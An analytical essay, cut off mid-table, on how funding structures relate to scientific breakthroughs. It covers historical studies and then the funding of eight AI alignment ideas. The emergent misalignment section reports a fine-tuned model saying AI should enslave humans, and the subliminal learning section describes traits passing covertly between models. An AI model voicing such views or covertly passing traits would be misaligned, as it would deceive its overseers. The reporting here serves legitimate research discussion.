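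Tracing breakthroughs back to their funding leaves out the failures, so it can't show how often each kind of grant leads to a breakthrough, which is what a funder needs to know. Suppose historians trace ten breakthroughs and find that exploratory grants paid for eight of them and targeted grants for two. Exploratory funding looks four times as good. But if funders had made 4,000 exploratory grants and only 500 targeted ones, the success rates would be 0.2% and 0.4%, and targeted grants would have done twice as well.

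Historians also have to decide how far back to trace a breakthrough and what to count. In the 1960s, two US agencies made these decisions differently and got nearly opposite answers.

### Hindsight and TRACES

The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending had produced better weapons. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military systems, from the Polaris missile to naval mines. They looked for technology in each system that its predecessor had lacked, and traced it back to "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found.

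Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, the summary published in *Science* in 1967, reported that better performance mostly came from combining many innovations, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the earlier system. It classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science, a finding that angered scientists. Undirected science, or research with no application in view, accounted for just 0.3%. According to AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, federal officials doubted that the results revealed much about basic research in general but were considering a similar investigation of it.

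The National Science Foundation, which mostly funds undirected research, paid for a study called TRACES, published in 1968. TRACES examined the origins of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
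| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| Earliest work counted | 1945 | 1850s |
| What counted | Ideas absent from the previous system | Research that contributed to the innovation, including its scientific origins |
| Share of undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The time window explains part of the gap. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected events and 38% of the mission-directed ones happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Of every 100 TRACES events, about 70 were undirected research, 20 were mission-directed research and 10 were development. Counting only the 20 years before each innovation leaves about 21 undirected events, 12 mission-directed ones and at most 10 from development. The undirected share falls from 70% to roughly half, which is still far above 0.3%.

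Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted. The Hindsight teams ignored any science that the old and new systems shared. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would far outnumber the 710 events. The TRACES researchers, by contrast, followed ferrites back to crystal chemistry in 1895. They also chose to study new kinds of product, while most of Hindsight's cases were improved versions of existing weapons.

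Some events are hard to classify. One of Hindsight's examples is six months of work at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, beginning in October 1957. Researchers found that they could calculate a satellite's entire orbit from the changing frequency of its radio signal during a single pass. The work could count as military research because it led to a navigation system for missile submarines, but the two physicists who started it later recalled that they first listened to Sputnik out of curiosity. The method also depends on the Doppler effect, which dates from 1842, a century too early for Hindsight to count.

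The Hindsight teams tried to correct for how much each funder had spent. The Defense Department had supplied about $10 billion of the $16 billion spent on relevant research between 1945 and 1963, or a little over 60%, yet it had directly or indirectly supported about 95% of the knowledge that its weapons used. This comparison is better evidence than a bare count of successes, but it still favours the department, because research for other agencies may have led to medicines or civilian aircraft, which the teams didn't examine. Differences between institutions disappeared under the same kind of comparison, with universities, companies and military laboratories producing useful events roughly in proportion to the money they received.

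Two of Hindsight's less famous findings matter more to an exploratory funder. In 85% of events, the researchers came up with a new solution to a fundamental problem someone had given them. In fewer than 5%, their job was to make somebody else's solution work. So most of this "directed" research specified the problem but left the approach open, which is close to what many funders mean by an open call.

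The teams also looked at a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case, the researcher had disagreed with colleagues about the merit of an approach, moved away and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several sources of money. That is sensible, but the sample included only dissenters who turned out to be right.

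### Key papers in heart and lung medicine

The American physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps thought Hindsight's conclusions would be dangerous if applied to medicine. In 1976, they published their own study of ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery. Specialists helped them choose the advances, and they and their consultants then picked 529 papers that had been essential to them. In 41% of the papers, the authors had no clinical aim. This was a fairly strict test, because even a brief mention of diagnosing, treating or preventing a disorder made a paper count as clinical.

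Comroe and Dripps also classified about 62% of the papers as basic research, a category that can include work done with a disease in mind, as studies of basic mechanisms often are. People who quote the study can choose between two very different percentages, but neither shows who paid for the work or on what terms. A heart charity may have funded a scientist with no interest in patients, and some of those who mentioned patients may have had grants that let them study anything.

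The study was influential enough that *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (Smith, 1987) returned to it eleven years later. Its main weakness is that experts decided which papers were essential, and other experts might have chosen differently. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues argued that nobody could reliably repeat the study. They used citations to trace advances in the care of newborn babies, and classified between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic. Newborn care may depend less on basic research than heart surgery does, but such a large difference is a good reason not to base a budget on the 41%.

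### Neural networks in Canada

Histories of single programmes show what the funder asked for and what it got, though they can't settle how often a kind of funding works either. The programme most relevant to AI is Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) launched in 2004. Its director, Geoffrey Hinton, believed that machines could learn through large networks loosely modelled on the brain, but most AI researchers had moved on to other methods. According to CIFAR's *Our story*, Hinton approached the institute with the idea, and the members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as well as neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks.

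CIFAR had known Hinton for two decades when it backed him on a subject he had proposed. CIFAR's *40 years* lists him in the first cohort of its first programme, on AI and robotics, in 1983.

The sums were small. *AI in Canada*, an online history, puts the original programme at about C$1 million a year. That figure is uncertain but fits the better records from later years. The programme, by then renamed, cost C$5.5 million in total from 2016 to 2021, according to an evaluation of CIFAR by Canada's innovation department (ISED, 2022). CIFAR mainly paid for researchers to meet and collaborate, while universities and government research councils covered most of the salaries and equipment. Programmes ran for five years at a time, and Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that most were renewed at least once.

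CIFAR chose the people and accepted their view of which direction was promising, though probably nobody there foresaw how far neural networks would go. But neural networks weren't new. Researchers had built them since the 1950s, and LeCun's were reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s. CIFAR helped an unorthodox line of research survive, as du Toit did for continental drift, which is valuable but different from finding an approach nobody had conceived. The programme's early years did produce a new technique, training a deep network one layer at a time, but the network from Hinton's group that transformed image recognition in 2012 didn't use it. That network relied on an older training method, a very large set of labelled images and fast graphics chips.

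CIFAR describes its own role as "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence". ISED is a more independent source, but it was evaluating its own grants and took its description of CIFAR's part in deep learning from a CIFAR strategic plan. Of the 160 CIFAR researchers who answered a survey by ISED's evaluators, 24% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Most of the others thought it might have gone ahead but with less scope, lower quality or delays. The evaluators warned that people who benefit from a programme may speak too well of it. The answers also concern work done after 2016, when neural networks were already popular.

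It is unclear how much difference CIFAR's funding made to deep learning. In 2011, a group outside the CIFAR programme, at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, won image-recognition contests with neural networks running on graphics chips. Without CIFAR, the breakthrough might have come a few years later or from somewhere else.

### BP's Venture Research Unit

The physicist Donald Braben came closer to pure exploratory funding. From 1980 to 1990, he ran a unit at the oil company BP that accepted ideas from any field, with no deadlines or peer review. He and his small staff talked to applicants at length and backed those they thought might change how people understood a subject. The scientists could change direction whenever they liked.

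Braben says the unit cost about £20 million over the decade and supported 26 groups, or roughly £770,000 per group including overheads. He says at least 14 of them made transformative discoveries. One grantee, Ken Seddon, worked on salts that are liquid near room temperature, a subject that became a large field of chemistry. Others studied how ants organise themselves without a leader. BP hadn't asked for any of this work, and most of it had little to do with oil. The company closed the unit in 1990.

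Unlike the other histories, Braben's record includes every group he funded, even the 12 he doesn't consider transformative. A success rate of 14 in 26 would be astonishing. In the earlier example of ten grants, long shots with a 5% chance of success were already worth half the budget. But Braben chose the scientists, decided what "transformative" meant and judged the results. He also had no comparison group, and scientists good enough to impress him might have made the same discoveries with other money. Chemists had known about liquid salts like Seddon's since 1914, for instance. An outside panel could make this record much more useful by judging all 26 groups alongside a similar set of scientists.

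### Molecular biology at the Rockefeller Foundation

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who became the Rockefeller Foundation's director of natural sciences in 1932, named a direction in advance. He thought the methods of physics and chemistry could transform biology, and in 1938 he called the new field "molecular biology". The historian Lily Kay estimated that the foundation spent about $25 million on it between 1932 and 1959. Weaver and his officers visited laboratories, chose promising people and paid for equipment such as ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them.

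They also persuaded researchers to change subject. Linus Pauling had been studying the structure of minerals and simple molecules, and moved towards proteins with Rockefeller money and encouragement. His move shows that a funder can bring in excellent people from another field, despite the high switching costs that Myers found at the NIH. However, Weaver had an advantage that funders today don't, because scientists in the 1930s had few other sources of large grants.

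Weaver was right about the field but did not foresee its greatest discovery. Most biologists of his time expected genes to be made of protein, and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 transformed the field. The foundation's early plans also included a scientific understanding of human behaviour that would help people control it, but the programme didn't deliver this.

Supporters of the programme often quote a count credited to the geneticist George Beadle, himself a grantee. Of 18 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work related to molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, 15 had received Rockefeller support, on average about 19 years before the prize. The count alone doesn't show that the foundation's officers were better than anyone else at picking future prizewinners. If a foundation funds most of the leading laboratories in a small field, most of the field's future prizewinners will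 have had its money.

The historian Pnina Abir-Am has argued that the foundation's role in creating molecular biology is exaggerated. She points out that its officers tended to favour established scientists and physical instruments, and that they turned down a proposed institute for a group of unconventional theoretical biologists in Cambridge.

### DARPA's programme managers

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958 as ARPA, lets individual programme managers make much of the decision about what to fund. They usually stay for three to five years, designing a programme, selecting the teams and stopping projects that aren't working. One of the best known, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, arrived in 1962 with a budget of roughly $10 million a year. He had already argued that people should be able to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed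 in a stack of punched cards and waited. He funded groups who shared this view, including a large one at MIT.

In 1966, Robert Taylor, a later head of the same office, obtained about $1 million to connect computers at different sites so that researchers could share expensive machines. The resulting network, ARPANET, began operating in 1969 and eventually grew into the internet. ARPA's managers foresaw the direction and chose the people, but they didn't anticipate email, which made up most of the traffic within a few years. They also didn't conceive the central technical idea, which was to break messages into small packets that travel separately. Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at a British government laboratory had each thought of it already.

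Success stories leave out programs like the same agency's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over a decade in pursuit of machine intelligence. It had a bold aim, capable managers and far more money than CIFAR gave Hinton. Yet the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that it produced some useful technology but did not achieve its goal.

In an independent study of ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its managers tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. This suggests that letting one person decide can change what gets funded, much as a golden ticket would, but it doesn't show that DARPA's approach leads to more breakthroughs.

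### What the four programmes have in common

In all four cases, one person had unusual control over the money or the programme, and cared more about the people than about detailed plans. Researchers also had several years of funding, or a good chance of renewal. The funders rarely specified a solution, although only Braben left the subject completely open. In at least three of the four cases, much of the achievement came from reviving, combining or building on existing ideas.

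Selection bias could produce most of this pattern. Suppose 200 programmes gave one confident person control, another 200 used committees, and each programme had a 2% chance of a famous breakthrough. Each group would produce about four. Writers would probably find the confident individuals more interesting, so funding histories would mostly be about them. Successful work on unfashionable ideas also makes a more interesting story. If Hinton had worked on a popular method in 2004, few people would now describe his funding as visionary.

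CIFAR's own accounts allow a rough check on whether its way of funding research explains the breakthrough, because the institute supported many other groups on similar terms. ISED lists 18 research programmes between 2016 and 2021, and the neural network programme received about 7% of the C$79 million spent on them. Quantum Materials, which CIFAR has supported since 1987, received slightly more. Several of these programmes did excellent work, but none has had an effect comparable to that of deep learning. Long-term funding, freedom and interdisciplinary meetings may have helped Hinton's group, but they weren't enough by themselves to produce a breakthrough on that scale.

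The cases where researchers disagreed with prevailing opinion are harder to explain away. CIFAR backed neural networks when most AI researchers had abandoned them, and Hindsight's dissenters needed a second funder because their colleagues rejected their approach. Even a few true cases show that a field's consensus can be wrong about a direction and that a fairly small amount of money can keep work on it going. To estimate how often that happens, historians would need to follow the dissenters who found a second funder and were still wrong.

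## Who paid for the alignment directions that surprised the field

Alignment is a young field, so we can often still find out who was paying a researcher when an idea first appeared. Eight ideas published between 2016 and 2025 make a useful sample because each surprised people in some way and other researchers then took it up. For each, an exploratory funder would want to know who was paying the researcher and on what terms, whether anyone had already asked for the idea in a published list of priorities, and who paid for the larger work that followed. Authors' acknowledgements are the best evidence of who paid, though some authors name no funder and few give the terms.

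Priority lists are harder to use as evidence, because a funder can list a problem without listing the approach that someone later takes to it. For example, a request for better ways to supervise AI systems covers a very wide range of approaches.

### Human preferences and circuits

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to get a high score, called a reward. Programmers often can't write a formula that rewards what they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained a second network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

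The method was surprising because it needed so little human effort. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and most of the tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of their time. Riad Akrour and two colleagues in France had been working on the basic idea, learning from preferences, since 2011, in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues describe their own main contribution as scaling the approach up.

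Staff at OpenAI and DeepMind did the work, and they mention no outside grant. However, OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to it in March 2017, three months before the paper appeared. The grant probably came too late to have prompted the research, but it shows that philanthropy could partly fund a salary at an AI laboratory.

Two of the researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also helped write a widely read list of AI safety problems in 2016. The list included how to supervise a system when human judgement is too expensive to use all the time, so the problem had been published before they worked on it. OpenAI later paid to apply the method to language models, and other AI companies followed.

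Circuits research has a better claim to be a surprising direction. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network one neuron at a time. They argued that parts of the network detect recognisable features, such as curves or dogs' heads, and that the connections between these parts form circuits a person can read as small algorithms. For example, the network detects a car by combining detectors for wheels and windows. As a test, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and it behaved much like the original.

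Most interpretability researchers at the time wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues expected to find "something quite messy" inside the network but found orderly structures, often with symmetries. They acknowledge that other researchers had already suggested parts of their theory.

All six of them worked at OpenAI. Chris Olah had made his first attempts in 2018, around the time he moved there from Google Brain, so we can't tell which employer paid for them. This approach doesn't seem to have been on any priority list. Open Philanthropy made interpretability one of four topics in a 2021 call for alignment projects, but Olah wrote that part of the call himself, so the funder was following the research.

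Olah then co-founded Anthropic, which paid to extend circuits research to language models. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Two of the main donors to alignment research therefore helped pay for the next stage of circuits research through investments, which no grants database would record.

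### Two ideas from mathematics

Probability theory allows someone to be unsure whether a coin landed heads, but not whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, because the rules of arithmetic already determine the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and sets the prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

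Since at least 1950, researchers had been listing properties that such probabilities should have. It was unexpected that so many of these properties, including reasonable beliefs about the algorithm's own beliefs, would follow from one condition about traders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where all five researchers worked, gives the example of estimating whether a program has a bug before anyone can prove it (*New paper*, 2016). The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, which Garrabrant and colleagues say they never intended. In a document from a 2016 grant file published by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher argued that a theory of this kind would still make it easier to design AI systems whose reasoning people can understand.

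MIRI's funding came mainly from donations, but ordinary donors didn't pay for all of this work. Garrabrant and colleagues credit a grant from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which gave out about $7 million in 2015, mostly from Elon Musk. MIRI received $250,000 of that for its alignment research, though we can't establish how much of the five salaries the grant covered. The 2015 call for proposals was broad, and MIRI's own research agenda had already named uncertainty about mathematics as a problem, so the researchers were again looking for an answer to a known problem.

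More money came after the result. MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* announced both the paper and a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, which had serious doubts about MIRI's research at the time. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher it respected had praised logical induction. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson called the paper "major", though he had discussed the work with the team. Few people outside the small field of agent foundations have built on it.

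Singular learning theory began much further from alignment. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to study statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The shape of the region containing these equivalent settings affects what a network learns, and the local learning coefficient is a measure of complexity based on that shape. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), researchers have used the coefficient to identify stages in a language model's training. They hope to learn when structures that matter for safety form, and how deeply a capability such as deception is built in.

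The theory may also explain why finished networks are hard to inspect, a problem few people would have taken to algebraic geometry. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) points out that a parameter in such a model has no unique role, so checking the parameters can't show whether the model learned what its designer intended.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was applying the theory to neural networks by 2020 as part of his university research. In 2023, he, Jesse Hoogland and two others proposed using it for alignment. We can't establish who was paying the other three at the time. The idea doesn't seem to have been on any funder's list. Hoogland and others then founded Timaeus, a nonprofit, and regrantors on Manifund gave it roughly $140,000 within a few months.

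Some of the later work has had public money. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the Timaeus approach as one of several routes to a general theory of how networks learn. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists support from three US government agencies and from companies including Amazon and Google. The grants are so numerous and varied, with several from the NIH, that they look more like the general income of a large research group than a sign that any of these funders wanted to fund singular learning theory.

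### Two ways into a language model's activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations for the word "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it was writing. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Another vector made a model talk about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% normally.

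In most programs, adding numbers to half-finished calculations would produce nonsense. The method needed no extra training and could work with as few as two prompts. Alexander Turner and colleagues ran it on one workstation, and Turner got several of the striking results in his first hour of using it.

Turner described himself as an independent researcher. His colleagues came from MIRI, MATS, Anthropic and elsewhere, and the team named no funder. Turner had received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund as a student, but we can't establish whether one was paying him in 2023. Some of the team had earlier studied a small network that moved a mouse through a maze to cheese, and changed its behaviour with the same kind of subtraction. Steering was therefore partly a by-product of a project on the goals that network had learned.

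Steering vectors don't seem to have been on any priority list, although image researchers had been using a similar method to add smiles to faces since 2016. Teams at universities, nonprofits and AI companies soon adopted steering vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes them as an especially prominent method for editing activations and examines why they often fail.

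Sparse autoencoders address a problem that Olah and colleagues encountered in 2020: many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in their network responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. This is probably because the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, ideally each with a single meaning, and describes each set of activations using only a few of them.

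In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried this on two small models. In automated tests, the patterns were easier to interpret than those from other methods, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer of the smaller model. One pattern responded only to apostrophes. The autoencoder also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. The main surprise was that the method worked this well when training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one graphics card.

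Cunningham and colleagues had an unusual mix of support. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Riggs, Open Philanthropy paid Robert Huben, and MATS helped Hoagy Cunningham. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied computing, and OpenAI gave credits for its models. Anthropic's staff published their own version, on a small language model, less than three weeks later.

Of the eight ideas, using dictionary learning to separate a network's mixed features fits the definition of a surprising direction least well. *Position* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders for images back to 2011. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers might "unfold" a network to separate its mixed features, and another team applied dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. Anthropic named a dictionary method as one possible solution in September 2022. That December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture,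 a venture-funded start-up, reported a trial on artificial data and a small language model. AI companies then paid for the expensive stage, and by May 2024 Anthropic had used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

### The surprises of 2025

In early 2025, a team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a research nonprofit, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. It behaved this way in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions. A model trained on the same code didn't do this if the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

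"Emergent Misalignment" reports an accidental finding. The researchers were testing whether models can describe habits they pick up in training, and the one trained on insecure code gave worrying answers about itself. Betley and Evans had a grant from Open Philanthropy, though we can't establish how much freedom its terms gave them. Other members of the team worked at universities, a nonprofit and the UK's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, published less than three weeks before the paper, included unintentional misalignment in one of its topics. The work was nearly finished by then, so the call can't have prompted it, and the topic was much broader than the finding.

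Several AI companies quickly put their own staff on the problem. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern in GPT-4o linked to the bad behaviour, then strengthened or weakened it by steering. So the money spent on these two 2023 methods had also paid for tools that helped explain a discovery nobody had foreseen.

Subliminal learning followed in July 2025. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers that contained nothing about owls. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers, and it then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that it depended on a shared starting point. The result was unexpected because developers had assumed they could make training data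 safe by removing harmful content.

Cloud and Le were receiving stipends from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Evans and Betley were also on this team. We can't establish whether the result was an accident. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals had listed hidden messages between models as a topic. That usually means a model encoding its reasoning, whereas here the trait passed between models without needing a code.

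### The eight ideas compared

| Idea | Who paid when it appeared | Had a published list asked for it? | Who paid to expand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind salaries | The problem, in 2016 | AI companies |
| Circuits (2020) | OpenAI salaries, perhaps Google's at first | No | Anthropic, then grants |
| Logical induction (2016) | MIRI salaries, from donations and a $250,000 grant | The problem, in MIRI's agenda | Open Philanthropy |
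| Singular learning theory (2023) | A university salary; otherwise unclear | No | Manifund's regrantors, later public grants |
| Activation steering (2023) | Unclear | No | Universities, nonprofits and AI companies |
| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Personal grants and MATS; Anthropic salaries | Yes, including the method | AI companies |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | An Open Philanthropy grant to two of the team; terms unclear | Only a broader topic | AI companies and others |
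| Subliminal learning (2025) | Anthropic stipends for the two lead researchers | Only a related topic | Too recent to say |

Two of the eight ideas came entirely from staff at AI companies, and a third came from company staff and an outside team at about the same time. Philanthropic money clearly helped fund the initial work on logical induction, sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment. Small, flexible grants or stipends for individual researchers helped with sparse autoencoders and subliminal learning, and perhaps with steering.

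None of the ideas can be traced to a call for proposals that specified the approach. The Future of Life Institute's grant for logical induction comes closest to a success for a formal call, but MIRI had chosen the problem before applying. Funders did much better when they supported people already working on a question or added money once a result existed. Open Philanthropy did both, paying two of the people who found emergent misalignment and increasing its support for MIRI after logical induction.

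Emergent misalignment was the only clearly accidental discovery, though steering was partly a by-product. The others came from deliberate attempts to answer a question, even when the answer surprised the researchers. Olah and his team set out to look inside a network and misjudged only how neatly organized it would be. Funders who want more discoveries like these can support work that starts with a clear question, but they have to let researchers follow an odd result, which a grant with fixed deliverables can prevent.

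Whether funders can find surprising directions depends on how strictly we define "surprising". If we exclude directions whose problem or method had already appeared on a list, we are left with circuits, singular learning theory, steering and the two findings of 2025. If we also exclude those for which a list had named a related topic, only the first three remain, and it is unclear who funded two of them.

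### When two teams have the same idea

Funding the first team made little difference to when the field got an idea if another team was about to publish it too. The two papers on sparse autoencoders appeared 19 days apart. Without the grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, alignment researchers would have had the method from Anthropic in October 2023 instead of September.

Steering is similar. Turner's team first described it in a blog post on 13 May 2023, and a Harvard group published a related method 24 days later. Turner and colleagues say the group developed it independently. The Harvard method used dozens of examples, while Turner's needed two, and it was meant only to make models more truthful, but someone starting from it could probably have found the simpler version.

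Two of the eight ideas had a rival within 24 days, which is good evidence that some of these ideas would have arrived soon anyway. As a rough calculation, suppose rivals turn up at random, and the average wait before someone else has the same idea is two years. The chance of a rival within 24 days is then about 3% for each idea, and the chance that at least two of the eight have one that quickly is also about 3%. If the average wait were six months, the chance for at least two would be about 26%. The two near-ties are weaker evidence about the other six ideas, because the average wait probably differs a great deal from idea to idea.

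The two autoencoder teams weren't fully independent, either. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn for comments on an early version, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists an A. Jermyn as a co-author on Anthropic's paper. Both teams had also read Anthropic's 2022 work on why neurons mix features. If news of the outside team's progress encouraged Anthropic to hurry, the grants made more difference than the 19-day gap suggests. The grants also paid for a test on public models that anyone could repeat, and for several people to learn this kind of research.

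About two weeks before Betley's team published its paper on emergent misalignment, researchers including Thilo Hagendorff at the University of Stuttgart reported that models trained to deceive people on some subjects also became more toxic. They hadn't found the full effect, but others might well have done so by following up their result.

Circuits, logical induction and singular learning theory had no such close rivals, so their funders may have brought them forward by years. But logical induction may have lacked rivals because few researchers thought the problem was worth solving. Rivals are most likely when many people can see that an idea is valuable, so a funder who insists on a large counterfactual effect will end up funding more ideas that hardly anyone else wants, some of which will have been neglected for good reason.

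### What a laboratory salary buys

AI companies' staff don't seem to have needed extra computing power to find circuits or learn to train systems on human preferences. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that Google had published years earlier. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one of their Atari experiments cost about $25 and the human feedback would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Apart from the salaries, a charity could have afforded either project.

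The salaries let Olah's team spend thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and four of them built tools for the project. Nobody had to promise a result to a panel beforehand. The project would have been hard to defend in a grant application. Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers had no shared sense of how to judge one another's work and worried that it looked too qualitative. If grant reviewers in alignment resemble the medical reviewers who gave low scores to very novel proposals, they might well have turned the project down.

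An independent funder could offer much of this without owning a laboratory, by paying a small team for three years and adding an engineer. It would find it harder to provide the company of other researchers. Olah and his coauthors thank dozens of colleagues, as well as neuroscientists who told them which of their methods were weak.

Computing power and model access became important later, when people wanted to know whether an idea worked on commercial models. Cunningham and colleagues could test sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, but only Anthropic could look inside Claude. Outsiders could still find emergent misalignment in GPT-4o because OpenAI sold a service for training its models on customers' data. So in these cases companies had a larger advantage in testing ideas at scale than in coming up with them.

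The evidence doesn't show that staff time produces more new directions per dollar than grants, because AI companies don't publish how many of their researchers are free to choose their own problems, or what those researchers cost. Companies are also better placed than grant recipients to get an idea noticed, since they can hire for it, build it into products and publicise the results. A direction counts as surprising only if others take it up, so the definition favours ideas from large companies.

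### Different lists and missing failures

A funder can't use these eight ideas to judge whether companies or outsiders are the better source, because someone else could easily have picked a different eight. The share that came entirely from company staff rises from two in eight to five in eleven if we add three more of their ideas: having two AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge them (OpenAI, 2018), training a model with feedback based on written principles (Anthropic, 2022), and using a weak model to supervise a stronger one (OpenAI, 2023). If we instead add AI control, eliciting latent knowledge and self-other overlap, which all began outside the large AI companies, the share falls to two in eleven.

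The finding that none of the directions came from a call specifying topics is more robust, because adding any of these six ideas wouldn't change it. But it may partly reflect timing. Before 2021, alignment funders published few calls that listed specific topics, so most of the earlier ideas could not have come from one. Large calls of this kind are newer still, and other researchers have had little time to build on most of the work they funded.

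The eight ideas also come from fewer than eight groups. Betley and Evans worked on both of the 2025 findings, while Olah worked on circuits and then on Anthropic's sparse autoencoders. This could be a reason to fund people who have already surprised the field. But well-known researchers also get money, colleagues and attention more easily for their next idea, which would produce the same pattern even if they were no better than others at finding new directions.

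MIRI's later history is a reason not to rely on a good record. After logical induction, it had more money and many of the same people, and from about 2017 it put much of its effort into new research directions that it kept mostly private. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that this work had largely failed. A list of surprising ideas includes only MIRI's success, but a funder who supported it in both periods would have paid for the expensive failure as well. The table also omits similar failures for every other funder.

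## What alignment prizes produced

Prizes are most likely to bring in unexpected ideas when there is a clear test of success, the people who could pass it are scattered and hard to identify, and they can try without spending much time or money. Contests in chemistry and software have often met these conditions, but organizers of alignment contests have had trouble finding a clear test.

### Why outsiders win contests

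In 2010, the management researchers Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that large companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could try to solve them for cash. The contests involved more than 12,000 scientists. Entrants were more likely to win if the problem was further from their own field, presumably because they knew methods that the companies' specialists hadn't tried.

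The entrants chose which problems to attempt, though. A physicist who enters a chemistry contest probably already has an idea that might work, so the result doesn't mean that a random physicist would beat a random chemist. In a related 2007 paper, nearly three quarters of the winners said they had based their entry at least partly on an existing solution.

Attracting more entrants can also make each of them try less hard. In 2011, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Lakhani examined 9,661 programming contests and found this effect, but a larger field was also more likely to include somebody with an exceptionally good answer. They treated problems that drew on more areas of knowledge as more uncertain, and on those problems the extra attempts outweighed the lost effort and improved the best result.

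As with grants, extra attempts help much less if they are correlated. If each approach has a 1% chance of working, 200 entries with different approaches have an 87% chance of at least one success. If the 200 entries share only ten approaches, the chance falls below 10%.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize began in November 2017. Entrants could publicly post any work on alignment, and the organisers paid for what they thought was best. The organisers were so pleased with the first round that they paid $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement*), but interest then fell quickly.

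| Round | Entries | Prizes | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
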